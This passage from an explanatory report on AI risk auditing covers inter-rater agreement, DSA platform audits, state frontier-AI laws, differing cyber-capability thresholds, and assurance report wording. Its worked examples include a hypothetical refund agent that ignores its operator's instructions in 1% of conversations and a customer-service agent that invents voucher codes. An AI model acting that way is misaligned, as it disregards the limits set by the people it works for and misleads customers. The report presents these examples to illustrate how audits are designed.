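If the retailer calls a system high-risk when it could reach level 3 or 4, the agent is high-risk for both departments, whereas finance alone would have called it medium. Keeping both definitions also improves the audit. An auditor using only customer care's definition might have ignored €60,000 in mistaken refunds, and one using only finance's would have missed the customers who were refused refunds.

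The auditor can ask both departments the same opening question, such as "What is the most serious mistake the agent made this year, and how did you learn of it?" Finance might describe a payment that did not match the accounts, while customer care might describe a complaint. The auditor checks different records for each answer but grades the findings on the same scale.

### Measuring how well the units agree

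The retailer next wants to know whether the two departments apply "high-risk" in the same way. They independently rate 50 AI systems.

| | Finance: high-risk | Finance: not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Customer care: high-risk | 10 | 10 |
| Customer care: not high-risk | 5 | 25 |

The departments agree on 35 of the 50 systems, or 70%. This sounds respectable, but they would agree on many systems even if each handed out its ratings at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study that classifies responses to AI incidents, gives the usual formula:

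Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Customer care rates 20 of the 50 systems high-risk (40%), and finance rates 15 high-risk (30%). If the ratings were unrelated, both departments would rate 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of systems high-risk and 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% not high-risk, so chance agreement is 54%.

Kappa = (0.70 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The departments reached about a third of the agreement possible beyond chance. Under a widely used scheme from 1977, values between 0.21 and 0.40 count as "fair". That label seems generous when the rating determines which systems get a thorough audit. The retailer would examine 10 systems if both departments had to flag them, and 25 if one flag were enough.

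With 50 systems, the estimate is also imprecise. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.07 to 0.62, so the true agreement could be barely better than chance or reasonably good. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to measures of data quality in medical AI, recommends reporting kappa with such a range and the plain percentage of agreement.

The percentage matters because kappa can be low when almost every case belongs to one category. In *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), a comparison of AI providers, raw agreement was 95.1% but kappa was only 0.29, because chance alone would have produced 93.0% agreement. The retailer would face the same problem if only two or three of its 50 systems were high-risk. It should then examine the individual disagreements and give the coefficient little weight.

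For a scale with several levels, analysts often use a weighted kappa, which treats a disagreement between levels 2 and 3 as less serious than one between 1 and 4. The choice of weights can change the result considerably. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters scored seven ways of governing AI systems in use. Their scores gave a kappa of 0.53 without weights, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights, which penalise large disagreements most heavily. The researchers had chosen quadratic weights before comparing any scores. The retailer should also choose its weights in advance, so that no one is tempted to report whichever figure looks best.

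Two studies suggest that written scales and reference cases may improve agreement between raters. Both used four-point scales and measured agreement with quadratically weighted kappa. In *Farsight* (2024), seven raters judged harms from AI applications by saying how strongly they agreed that each harm was likely or severe. Average kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, little better than chance. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors used a published rubric to score the strength of security controls in 30 instances, and kappa was 0.73. They gave the same score only 60% of the time, but were within one level of each other in 96.7% of cases. The raters in the two studies were judging different things, and the strength of a control may be easier to judge than the severity of a harm, but the gap is large enough to make a rubric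 worth trying.

Compliance audits need reference cases too. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters independently sorted 87 of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into three categories. Agreement between pairs of raters, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.46 to 0.83 across pairs and categories. If people who study the same legal text can differ this much, two departments may well read a company rule differently even when neither has anything to gain.

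The retailer can learn most from the 15 systems its departments disagreed on. If eight of the ten that only customer care flagged involve personal data, one reference case about personal data might resolve most of those ten disagreements. To check whether the reference case helped, the departments should rate systems they have not yet discussed, because on the old ones they may only repeat what they agreed in the meeting. Even a kappa of 1 would not show that the ratings are correct, because both departments could overlook the same harm.

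### Projects that move outside the company

Strict internal rules give managers a reason to buy a risky system instead of building it. Suppose customer care needs three months of review to develop its own agent, while finance needs only a signature to buy a similar one from a vendor. The next manager who wants an agent will probably buy it. Floridi calls a version of this "ethics dumping", meaning the export of unethical work to places or organisations with weaker rules.

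Both AstraZeneca papers therefore call for applying the same requirements to all AI systems a company uses, whoever made them. They present outsourcing as a danger but do not report that any AstraZeneca manager outsourced for this reason. They also show how hard it is to examine a system from outside. When auditors asked about one system's training data, an employee replied that he had tried and failed to get access to it, and that they would have to ask the external partner.

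Mökander and colleagues recommend adding ethical criteria to the existing purchasing process, which avoids another layer of approval. This could mean that the retailer buys an agent only if the vendor agrees by contract to share test results, give notice of new versions and let the retailer run its own tests. A vendor may refuse, especially if the retailer is a small customer. The retailer should then record the missing evidence as a risk and decide whether to buy the system anyway. Treating the system as low-risk because nobody can examine it would reward the vendor for secrecy.

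An auditor can also look for signs that this is happening. If a unit abandons a project after a high rating and a supplier delivers something similar six months later, the auditor should compare the checks each version had to pass.

### Whether a unit can define its risks away

A unit can use a local definition of risk to escape the audit. Finance, for example, might define a risk as any loss to the company above €100,000. Its records would then omit the refused refunds and the disclosed address, and the auditor would find that finance had followed its definition. Units have a motive to do this because a higher rating brings more work.

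A related argument arose at AstraZeneca over which systems counted as AI. One manager objected that his area was "not doing any AI projects", only large-scale analysis with long-established statistical techniques. He may well have been right, since other managers and statisticians also warned that too broad a definition would burden systems that already worked well. The internal audit department feared that too narrow a definition would leave risks unnoticed. An auditor can't tell from the manager's statement alone whether he had a sound reason to exclude his area or just found it convenient.

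EU law allows a similar kind of self-classification but requires a record of it. If a system's use is on the AI Act's high-risk list, the provider can still conclude that the system poses no significant risk. The provider must then document its reasons before putting the system on the market and register the system in an EU database. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, the amendment simplifies registration but keeps both duties, and national authorities should be able to request the assessment.

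A company can copy this arrangement. A unit that rates a system below the level suggested by the common scale would record its reasons, still enter the system in the inventory, and share those reasons with the central body on request. More importantly, when a unit defines risk, it should be able to add harms to the company's list but not remove any. Finance could add the loss of a supplier's discount, for example, but not remove the disclosure of an address.

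The central body should also check ratings that nobody disputes. In the retailer's case, 25 of the 50 systems were flagged by neither department. If the central body re-rates 10 of these at random and agrees with every rating, as many as five of the 25 could still deserve a higher one, at 95% confidence. With so few systems, it might as well check them all. It can also compare the ratings with complaints, since a system rated low-risk needs another look if customers keep complaining about it.

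These safeguards work only if the central body can overrule a unit in practice. If that body reports to the director whose projects it reviews, or has two employees to review several hundred systems, the objection is sound. The company would then do better to impose one definition based on harm to people, even though it would miss some of the problems that only finance would notice.

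## One audit regime across companies that define risk differently

The retailer's departments can settle a dispute about risk because a central body can overrule either of them. Competing companies have no such body above them, and few would voluntarily adopt a rival's definitions. Lawmakers often respond by combining the two kinds of audit. They require each company to assess its own risks and decide how to reduce them, and an auditor then checks that the company did so and kept its promises.

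Under this kind of regime, the company makes an open-ended assessment of its risks, and the auditor mainly checks compliance, often against criteria that the company wrote. The EU has applied one to the largest online platforms since 2023, and American states have begun to build similar regimes for AI developers.

### What the check proves when the company wrote the criteria

Suppose a law requires retailers to answer complaints about their AI agents "promptly", lets each retailer define the word, and requires a yearly audit. The auditor passes a retailer that meets its own deadline for at least 95% of complaints.

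| Retailer | Its own deadline | Answered by that deadline | Verdict | Answered within 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 hours | 90% | Fail | 99% |
| B | 72 hours | 97% | Pass | 97% |
| C | 14 days | 98% | Pass | 40% |

Retailer C's pass shows only that it set a deadline and usually met it, since 60% of its customers wait more than three days for an answer. Retailer A is the fastest of the three but fails because it set the shortest deadline. It could pass next year by changing its deadline to 72 hours, without answering anyone sooner.

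The auditor can repair much of this by also reporting the last column, which comes from the same records as the verdict.

Checking a company against its own promise is still useful because it makes it harder for the company to advertise one policy and follow another. Customers and regulators can also dispute a deadline once the company publishes it. But the promise has to be specific, because no auditor could fail a retailer for breaking a promise to "take complaints seriously".

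### Duties and audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, including the spread of illegal content and threats to fundamental rights, elections, public health and minors. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. Under Article 37, they must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with these and other duties. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) describes the last step, in which a company corrects any deficiencies and documents the corrections in an audit implementation report.

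The regime will soon cover a general-purpose AI service. According to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and its owner has until January 2027 to comply. The Commission has now designated 28 services.

The first 19 services published their audit reports at the end of 2024. KPMG (2025), which conducts such audits itself, found that the reports had a generally consistent structure and that 17 of them used ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard that comes from financial auditing. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) lists the techniques the standard offers: inspecting records, watching a process, asking staff, confirming facts with third parties, and repeating a procedure independently. These audits should have been easy to compare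 if a common procedure were enough.

### The same verdict from different benchmarks

The DSA contains many words like "promptly", and the auditors mostly left platforms to define them. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) examined the accounting firm EY's audit of Facebook. EY copied the text of the law as its criteria and added any definitions Facebook's management had supplied. It had agreed with Meta, Facebook's owner, not to give opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel found no case in which EY called a definition insufficient.

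Some of those definitions matter a great deal to users. Facebook defined "timely" decisions on complaints as 72 hours, and "frequently" posting clearly illegal content as seven infringements in a year, which leads to a 24-hour block. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient. An auditor could confirm that Facebook blocks people after the seventh infringement without examining why it set the threshold there.

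Platforms also defined the same words differently. The DSA requires platforms to give users a "directly and easily accessible" way to change how their recommender system selects what they see. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* compares the definitions that platforms gave their auditors. Pinterest specified a pop-up on the homepage and, afterwards, a two-click route through the settings. Snap defined "easily accessible" as "available to all users", although its separate definition of "directly" required the option to be visible. Google and X supplied no definition.

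The auditors also used different tests. YouTube's auditor compared recommendations before and after changing the options. Facebook's auditor checked that the option existed and was easy to reach, but did not explain how it judged that. X's auditor cut back its planned tests of other recommender duties because the experts it needed were unavailable.

The clearest example of the same verdict meaning different things is in Annabell's *DSA Audits*, which compares eight audits of one duty. Platforms must let users declare that a post is commercial, and must make the declaration visible to others. All eight platforms passed, although seven offered a labelling tool and X expected people to type a hashtag such as #ad. The only procedure all eight auditors used was asking the people in charge how the platform handled such posts. Five checked whether the label was visible, and two checked whether it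 had been translated. Only one report gave a sample size, which was a single video.

The use of different audit firms only partly explains these differences. EY conducted five of the eight audits, and Annabell found that the level of detail varied considerably among those five. A regulator could not have made the verdicts comparable just by requiring every platform to hire the same firm.

Definitions can even determine whether auditors record a harm. The DSA prohibits platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling to anyone they know "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor. Solarova and colleagues report that Meta's auditors accepted the age a user had stated as reasonable certainty. Under that definition, a 13-year-old who claims to be 19 counts as an adult, so showing the child profiled advertisements breaks no rule. YouTube's auditors wrote that they had validated how the platform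 separates minors from adults but published no method or accuracy figures.

Solarova and colleagues also noticed that admitting uncertainty seemed to keep a platform from getting a positive verdict. TikTok's auditors said they lacked evidence about changes to its recommender systems over the whole period, and gave a negative conclusion. YouTube got a positive conclusion without published figures to support it. The comparison covers only the public versions of four reports, so YouTube's auditors may have had better evidence than they disclosed. Still, a reader who saw only the verdicts might trust the less candid report more.

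Weak evidence is a problem for simpler duties too. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined the audits of 19 services and found significant difficulties in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices.

### How auditors judged the platforms' own risk assessments

Auditors had even less guidance on Articles 34 and 35, because the law sets no benchmark for a good assessment of systemic risk. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 first-round reports. Most auditors checked only whether the platform had documented a process and linked each risk to a mitigation measure. They usually gave a positive opinion.

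A platform must carry out an extra assessment before it launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on its risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. They did not say that any particular launch should have triggered an assessment. Saying so would have required them to decide what impact is critical.

Holznagel argues that the auditor's legal duty to assess compliance includes judging whether the platform found the right risks and took suitable measures. He accepts that these judgements would be subjective but thinks they would help, because differing interpretations could gradually lead to a shared one, much as differing court rulings do. That seems right as long as auditors publish their reasoning along with their verdicts, so that others can learn from the disagreements.

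One auditor, FTI Consulting, did judge substance. It gave X negative opinions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk, the only ones in the first round. X has a policy of leaving more borderline posts online but showing them to fewer people. X treated this policy only as a protection, while FTI expected it to consider that the policy might also create risk. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations and replaced FTI with BDO.

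BDO gave no opinion on X's compliance with the duties the Commission was investigating. It followed guidance from an industry group of large audit firms, which argues that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor hasn't seen. In the first round, auditors had already withheld opinions on systemic risk for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The audits therefore provided the least information about the services that most concerned the regulator. A withheld opinion isn't evidence of compliance, as the Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products.

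These gaps make overall statistics hard to interpret. Using KPMG's figures, Gjorgjiev (2026) reports that positive opinions rose from 72% in the first audit year to 79% in the second, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Platforms may have improved, but the figures appear to exclude duties on which auditors gave no opinion, because these shares and the share of positive opinions with comments add up to 100% in both years. When BDO withheld opinions where FTI had given negative ones, the negative share could fall even if X's conduct stayed the same.

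In July 2025, the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, which gave companies and auditors a common benchmark. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their own procedures with these guidelines. Pornhub again refused to verify ages across its site, arguing that this would endanger adults' privacy and push people to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors. But FTI had criticised X before the guidelines existed, so the choice of auditor may matter as much as the benchmark.

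Companies still decide how to describe newer risks. Scott and Jahangir report that X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but described the risk as coming mostly from images made elsewhere. The Commission was investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, had generated such images. An auditor who accepted X's description could judge the company's risk assessment complete without ever examining Grok.

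### Who sets the criteria for AI developers

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models, now face several versions of this hybrid. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as, roughly, the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Each developer decides which model abilities would make such an incident a real possibility.

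*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law leaves developers to design their safety practices and disclose the evidence because they have most of the technical expertise. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims. California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be and which companies the rules should cover. A framework that commits a company to "appropriate testing" would be almost impossible to violate, so the amount of detail required largely determines what verification can achieve.

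New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions, requirements and enforcement in the three states as nearly identical. OpenAI supports the approach as the basis for a national standard. The main difference is that Illinois also requires audits. According to DLA Piper (2026), the act that its governor signed on 6 July 2026 is the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models. The audits must be annual, and the law regulates what auditors may access and what developers must publish.

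An independent auditor should make it harder for a developer to ignore its own framework. But if the auditor checks only whether the developer followed that framework, Illinois will repeat what happened with Facebook's 72 hours. The state could reduce the problem by having auditors also report which promises were too vague to test.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, specifies more of what developers must assess. Signing is voluntary and helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also bring in outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and report to the European Commission's AI Office. Each developer still sets its own levels of acceptable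 risk, so two signatories can examine the same four risks and disagree about what is acceptable.

The least binding arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers a company should have: controls on its models, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports and ensures the company fixes problems. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and prevent models from getting into other systems in unintended ways.

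The accord creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation, and President Trump called it "morally binding". The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. This could produce common criteria sooner than legislation would, but the companies under audit would write them.

| Regime | Who sets the criteria | Who checks | What remains open |
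|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The law sets the scale of harm, and each developer writes its framework | Government bodies | How detailed a framework must be |
| Illinois's act | Much the same | An independent auditor, every year | What to do about a weak framework that the developer follows |
| EU code of practice | The code names four risks, and each developer sets acceptable levels | The AI Office, with outside evaluators unless an exception applies | Whether the levels are comparable |
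| White House accord | The companies | An internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee | The standards themselves, and what happens if a company ignores them |

### Three definitions of dangerous cyber ability

In 2025, three developers published frameworks that defined dangerous cyberattack capability differently. OpenAI's "High" threshold covered a model that could remove obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The February version of Google DeepMind's framework covered a model that could help enough with high-impact attacks to cut their cost to a tenth or less. One of Meta's thresholds covered a model that could fully automate a break-in at a corporate-scale network that followed best security practice.

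Suppose a model can carry out an attack from start to finish on a medium-sized company with ordinary defences, but fails against a large network with excellent defences. Suppose it also cuts the cost of a major attack by 80%.

| Developer | Would the model reach this threshold? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Probably, if the medium-sized company counts as reasonably well defended |
| Google DeepMind | No, because the cost falls to a fifth, not a tenth |
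| Meta | No, because the best-defended network resists the attack |

If all three developers had built this model, OpenAI would probably have to treat it as dangerous, while the other two could conclude it was below these thresholds. An auditor could truthfully report that each developer had followed its own framework. A customer comparing the reports would see three passes and might assume the developers had handled the model the same way.

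No threshold is obviously the right one. The cost of an attack is closer to what matters to attackers, but it is hard to measure. A break-in at a test network is easier to observe, but the result depends on how well the network was built. To make the verdicts comparable, the auditor would have to report the test results alongside the threshold, so that readers could apply another company's threshold to the same results. The auditor should also record the framework's version, because developers revise these documents.

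### Shared taxonomies and mappings

A risk taxonomy is an organised list of risks. If every company used the same one, an auditor could at least see which risks each company had left out. But existing taxonomies have limited overlap. In 2024, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI Risk Repository compared 43 taxonomies of AI risk, using 23 categories of its own. On average, a taxonomy mentioned 34% of the categories, or about eight, and the broadest mentioned 70%.

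If two classifications each chose eight of the 23 categories at random, they would share about three (8 × 8 ÷ 23 ≈ 2.8). Real classifications probably share more, because many writers mention familiar risks such as discrimination. Writers who cover few categories don't necessarily disagree with the others, since someone who writes about cyberattacks has no reason to list every social harm. But an auditor who takes criteria from only one classification will probably miss some risks that others include.

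Companies can also use the same word to mean different things. Davis and colleagues counted 33 qualities that audits claimed to assess across their 58 documents. In one document, "trust" included fairness, autonomy, transparency, reliability, safety and security. If another company uses "trust" to mean only that customers say they like its chatbot, listing both audits under "trust" makes them look more alike than they are.

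A mapping is a table that links each item in one framework to the matching item in another. It can save a company from preparing the same evidence twice. But an ordinary mapping would put all three definitions of dangerous cyber ability in one row, labelled "cyber misuse", and hide the differences between them. A useful mapping would give each framework's threshold, the test for it and what the company must do when a model reaches it. It should also mark partial matches, such as a company's hacking rule that covers people who misuse the model but not a model that breaks into systems by itself.

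Shared lists of risks help regulators only if someone keeps track of the evidence behind them. The DSA requires a board of European regulators to publish a yearly overview of the most prominent systemic risks. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the first overview as largely a descriptive compilation that doesn't clearly link particular claims to their sources. A platform could copy every risk from such a list into its own assessment and learn little about which ones matter for its service.

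### Common thresholds and the danger of fixing a poor measure

The platforms' audits are a strong argument for common thresholds. Without such thresholds, a regulator can't tell whether a company got a better verdict because its service is safer or because it chose an easier definition, and companies have a reason to choose easy definitions. The Knight-Georgetown Institute calls for common definitions of the most important terms and minimum standards of evidence, but it doesn't want to standardise everything, because companies and regulators are still learning which methods work.

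The opposing worry is that regulators will lock in a poor measure before anyone understands the risk. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that there is little agreement on AI's key risks, and that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intended. Solarova and colleagues warn that rigid standards might not suit different platforms or keep up with changing algorithms.

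Making a rule more precise can also make it less relevant to the risk. Bodkin and colleagues quote a researcher on the danger that AI will speed up its own development: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk itself. Suppose regulators define dangerous cyber ability as solving 70% of a fixed set of hacking exercises. Auditors could apply this threshold consistently, but a developer could keep its model at 69% by leaving similar exercises out of its training, even if the model was just as useful to real attackers.

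Thresholds can cause harm even when they measure something real. CERRE's *Evaluating systemic risk management under the DSA* proposes benchmarks for terrorist content that balance preventing exposure against protecting fundamental rights. A platform judged only on how rarely users see such content could score very well by deleting news reports about attacks. A second threshold, on how often the platform removes lawful posts, would expose this.

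Regulators can standardise what companies report before setting any limits. The Commission did this for the platforms' transparency reports, which have had to follow common templates since July 2025. A template can fix the terms and units without setting an acceptable level of harm. Once several years of data show that a measure tracks real harm, regulators can add a limit, with a date on which they must review it.

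Waiting for good data is a mistake if the possible harm is severe and irreversible. A crude limit is better than none in such cases, as long as companies may set a stricter one and auditors keep looking for what it misses. For the dangerous cyber abilities, regulators could at least require every developer to run one common test and publish the result. The public could then see how much the developers' judgements differ, though the test would not settle which threshold is right.

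### Licensed private verifiers

Another proposal, which Bodkin and colleagues attribute to Hadfield and Clark, is for governments to license private organisations to check whether AI developers comply with the rules. Governments often lack the staff to examine models themselves, and a private verifier might be able to hire specialists and change its methods faster than a public agency. The government would keep control by deciding who may hold a licence.

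Some American states have taken steps in this direction. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on some of the bills, describes two Californian measures in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to write standards for independent verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and prohibits anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia has instructed a commission to study licensing and recommend legislation.

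A California Assembly analysis of SB 813, written while the bill was pending, distinguishes a minimum compliance standard from a more advanced safety standard. The state would designate verifiers with expertise in judging whether a system goes substantially beyond the minimum. The advanced standard could reward developers for doing more than the law requires, which a pass-or-fail check can't do. It will work only if the standards make clear what counts as better. Otherwise, one verifier might give an "advanced" rating for extensive documentation and another for a model that is harder to misuse.

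Licensing can keep unqualified firms out and give the state a way to punish careless ones. It doesn't by itself make verdicts comparable. DSA auditors already have to prove their expertise and independence, but their benchmarks still varied. A developer could also do what X did and replace a critical verifier with a more cautious one, since both would hold a licence. (How far the auditor's dependence on the client should reduce a reader's confidence is a separate matter.)

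A licensing agency could test its verifiers for consistency by giving, say, five of them the same anonymised file on a model and asking each for a verdict and reasons. If two pass the model and three fail it, the agency should clarify the criteria before it blames any verifier. It could then publish the file as a reference case, as the retailer did for home addresses. The agency should also have to approve any change of verifier, and read the previous verifier's findings before it does.

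Verifiers need access as well as a licence. The AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluator's independence, access and transparency. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the standard covers access to the system, data and documentation, but doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system. An evaluator could therefore satisfy AEF-1 without learning whether the developer's staff follow the company's safety framework.

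### Audits along a supply chain

Companies that define risk differently may also depend on one another. For example, a retailer can't see how a developer trained the language model behind its customer-service agent, and the developer doesn't know that the retailer has connected the model to a payment system. Each company can define its risks so that the other is responsible for the dangerous part.

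Suppose a developer promises that its model follows a business customer's instructions in 99% of test conversations, and an auditor confirms it. A retailer that uses the model as a refund agent promises to instruct it never to pay more than €200 without approval, and another auditor confirms that the instruction exists. Both companies pass. But if the agent handles 400,000 conversations a year and ignores its instructions in 1% of them, it does so 4,000 times, and neither auditor has checked whether the payment system would stop an unapproved refund above €200.

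Davis and colleagues found this division in their review. Audits of general-purpose models mostly separated the technical risks of the model from the risks of its use, and the model's provider and the company using it rarely worked together to trace risks through the whole chain. Under 30% of the documents dealt with general-purpose, generative or multi-modal systems (those that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images), and only about a quarter discussed involving outside vendors. Companies may cooperate more than this mostly academic literature suggests, under unpublished contracts.

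A supplier can also cause a problem that no test of the model would detect. Davis and colleagues describe Belo, an Argentine financial technology company that suddenly lost its access to Anthropic's Claude. The loss disrupted service for more than 60 accounts, and the company could appeal only through an online form. Cutting off a customer may reduce the provider's risk of misuse, but it is a serious supply failure for the customer. An audit based on only one company's definition of risk would probably miss one of these effects.

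Auditors in other industries can examine more of the chain. Aircraft makers have long had to audit how parts from different suppliers work together, and they test the complete system for system-level faults. For medical devices, regulators in several countries can rely on a single audit programme that gives them full access to the systems under audit. These industries have had decades to agree on standards, and their regulators can keep a product off the market, a power the retailer does not have over a developer.

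The retailer can still connect the two audits by asking the developer to list the conditions under which its safety claims hold, such as a limit on the payments an agent can make without approval. The retailer's auditor can then check each condition and test the complete agent, including the payment system, whenever the developer releases a new version. Retailers that use the same model could also jointly commission one audit of it, which would give them more influence over the developer and save the developer from answering the same questions dozens of times.

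## What an audit report can claim

A retailer that relies on an audit of its supplier's language model usually sees the report but not the evidence. Accountants use standard wordings for their conclusions so that readers can tell how much work supports each one. AI auditors have begun to adopt these wordings, although many AI audits don't meet the conditions for using them.

### Three kinds of report

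ISAE 3000, the standard behind most of the first audits of large online platforms, has two levels of assurance. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), a national edition of the international text, defines them by the risk that the auditor reaches a wrong conclusion. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether they found anything that suggests a problem.

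The IAASB, the international board that wrote ISAE 3000, also wrote *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020), which covers a third kind of report, on agreed-upon procedures. The client and the auditor agree on exact steps, and the auditor carries them out and reports the facts. The auditor gives no opinion, so readers have to draw their own conclusions.

The table applies all three to the retailer's rule that an employee must approve every refund above €200.

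| Kind of report | Typical work | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | Test whether the approval step is well designed, then check a sample of refunds | "In our opinion, employees approved large refunds as the policy requires, in all material respects." |
| Limited assurance | Interview the manager and compare quarterly totals of refunds and approvals | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that large refunds lacked approval." |
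| Agreed-upon procedures | Compare 60 refunds, chosen in an agreed way, with the approval records | "Two of the 60 refunds had no valid approval." |

"In all material respects" means the auditor ignored failures too small to affect a reader's decisions. The limited-assurance wording sounds almost as strong as the opinion, so the auditor must tell readers that the assurance is substantially lower. Even under limited assurance, an auditor who finds a warning sign, such as a mismatch in the quarterly totals, has to keep investigating until it is clear whether something is materially wrong.

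Auditors don't normally attach a percentage to either level of assurance. An auditor may calculate from a sample, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of refunds lacked approval, but the 95% accounts only for the chance that the sample was unrepresentative, not for the chance that some approvals were forged.

### Why assurance needs suitable criteria

In an audit opinion, the auditor compares something with a criterion. Readers would learn little from "In our opinion, the ranking tool is fair," because a tool can be fair by one definition and unfair by another, as in the COMPAS dispute.

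ISAE 3000 therefore requires criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and it expressly rejects vague descriptions of expectations. A criterion is reliable if different auditors would get reasonably consistent results with it. A set of criteria is complete if it includes everything that could reasonably affect the reader's decision. An impact ratio of at least 80% for women is a reliable criterion, but whether it is complete depends on the reader. An employer worried about age discrimination would also need a criterion that covers age.

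An auditor can normally presume that criteria set by law are suitable, unless something indicates otherwise. That presumption usually holds for New York's rules for hiring tools. But if the auditor can see that pooling two employers' data hides a large disparity, the disparity is arguably such an indication, and the auditor should at least disclose it.

These requirements also apply to limited assurance, so an auditor can't make an open-ended review qualify by offering this lower level of assurance. If there are no suitable criteria, the auditor should normally decline to take on the work as an assurance engagement. In accountants' terms, much open-ended review is consulting, which involves finding facts, defining problems and recommending changes.

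After an open-ended risk assessment, the auditor can report each problem with its evidence, describe where and how the team searched, and give a judgement, labelled as such, of how serious each problem is. But the auditor can't conclude that no serious problems remain.

An auditor can also combine the two. If suitable criteria exist for refund approvals but not for the agent's advice, the auditor can give assurance on the approvals alone and state that it does not cover the whole agent. The open-ended findings then belong in a separate part of the report, so that readers don't mistake them for part of the opinion.

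### Two model conclusions

Suppose an auditor checks the applicant-ranking tool at three employers and aims for reasonable assurance. The conclusion might read:

> In our opinion, except at employer C, version 4.2 of the ranking tool met the criterion in all material respects from 1 January to 30 June 2026. The criterion requires the tool to select women for warehouse jobs at no less than 80% of the rate for men at each employer. At employer C, which received 8% of the applications, it selected women at 70% of the rate for men.

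The opinion supports the conclusion that the tool met the limit at employers A and B during those six months and missed it at employer C. It provides no evidence that the tool treats older applicants fairly, that it scores equally qualified men and women equally, or that version 4.3 will perform as well.

This is a qualified conclusion, which accountants use when a problem is material but confined. If the tool had missed the limit at all three employers, the auditor would have given an adverse conclusion, meaning the tool did not meet the criterion. If the vendor had withheld most of the applicants' data, the auditor would have had to disclaim a conclusion or withdraw.

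An open review of the customer-service agent might end like this:

> In March 2026, two auditors and five testers spent four weeks looking for ways the retailer's agent could cause harm. They confirmed two problems. In 20 replays of one complaint about a late parcel, the agent invented a voucher code six times. Employees also approved refunds for missing parcels before the courier had updated its records, and at least one of those parcels had arrived. We consider the second problem more serious because a dishonest customer could exploit it repeatedly. We did not examine the payment system. We give no opinion on whether the agent has other problems or is safe to use.

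Readers can conclude that both problems existed in March, but not that the agent invents codes for 30% of customers with late parcels, because the testers replayed only one conversation. The auditors ranked the two problems by their own judgement, and a reader who cares more about misled customers could reasonably reverse the order. As with any open search, the number of problems listed doesn't show how safe the agent is.

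Reporting the number of test sessions and what they covered would be more useful than adding "We found no other serious problems." That sentence resembles limited assurance, but no criterion here defines a serious problem.

### What the report must disclose

Both conclusions depend on details that a reader can't reconstruct, so the auditor has to supply them.

| Disclosure | Example | Mistake it prevents |
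|---|---|---|
| System version and period | Version 4.2, January to June | Applying the result to version 4.3 |
| Access | The agent's replies and the refund log, but not the language model's training data | Assuming that the auditor could have found hidden behaviour |
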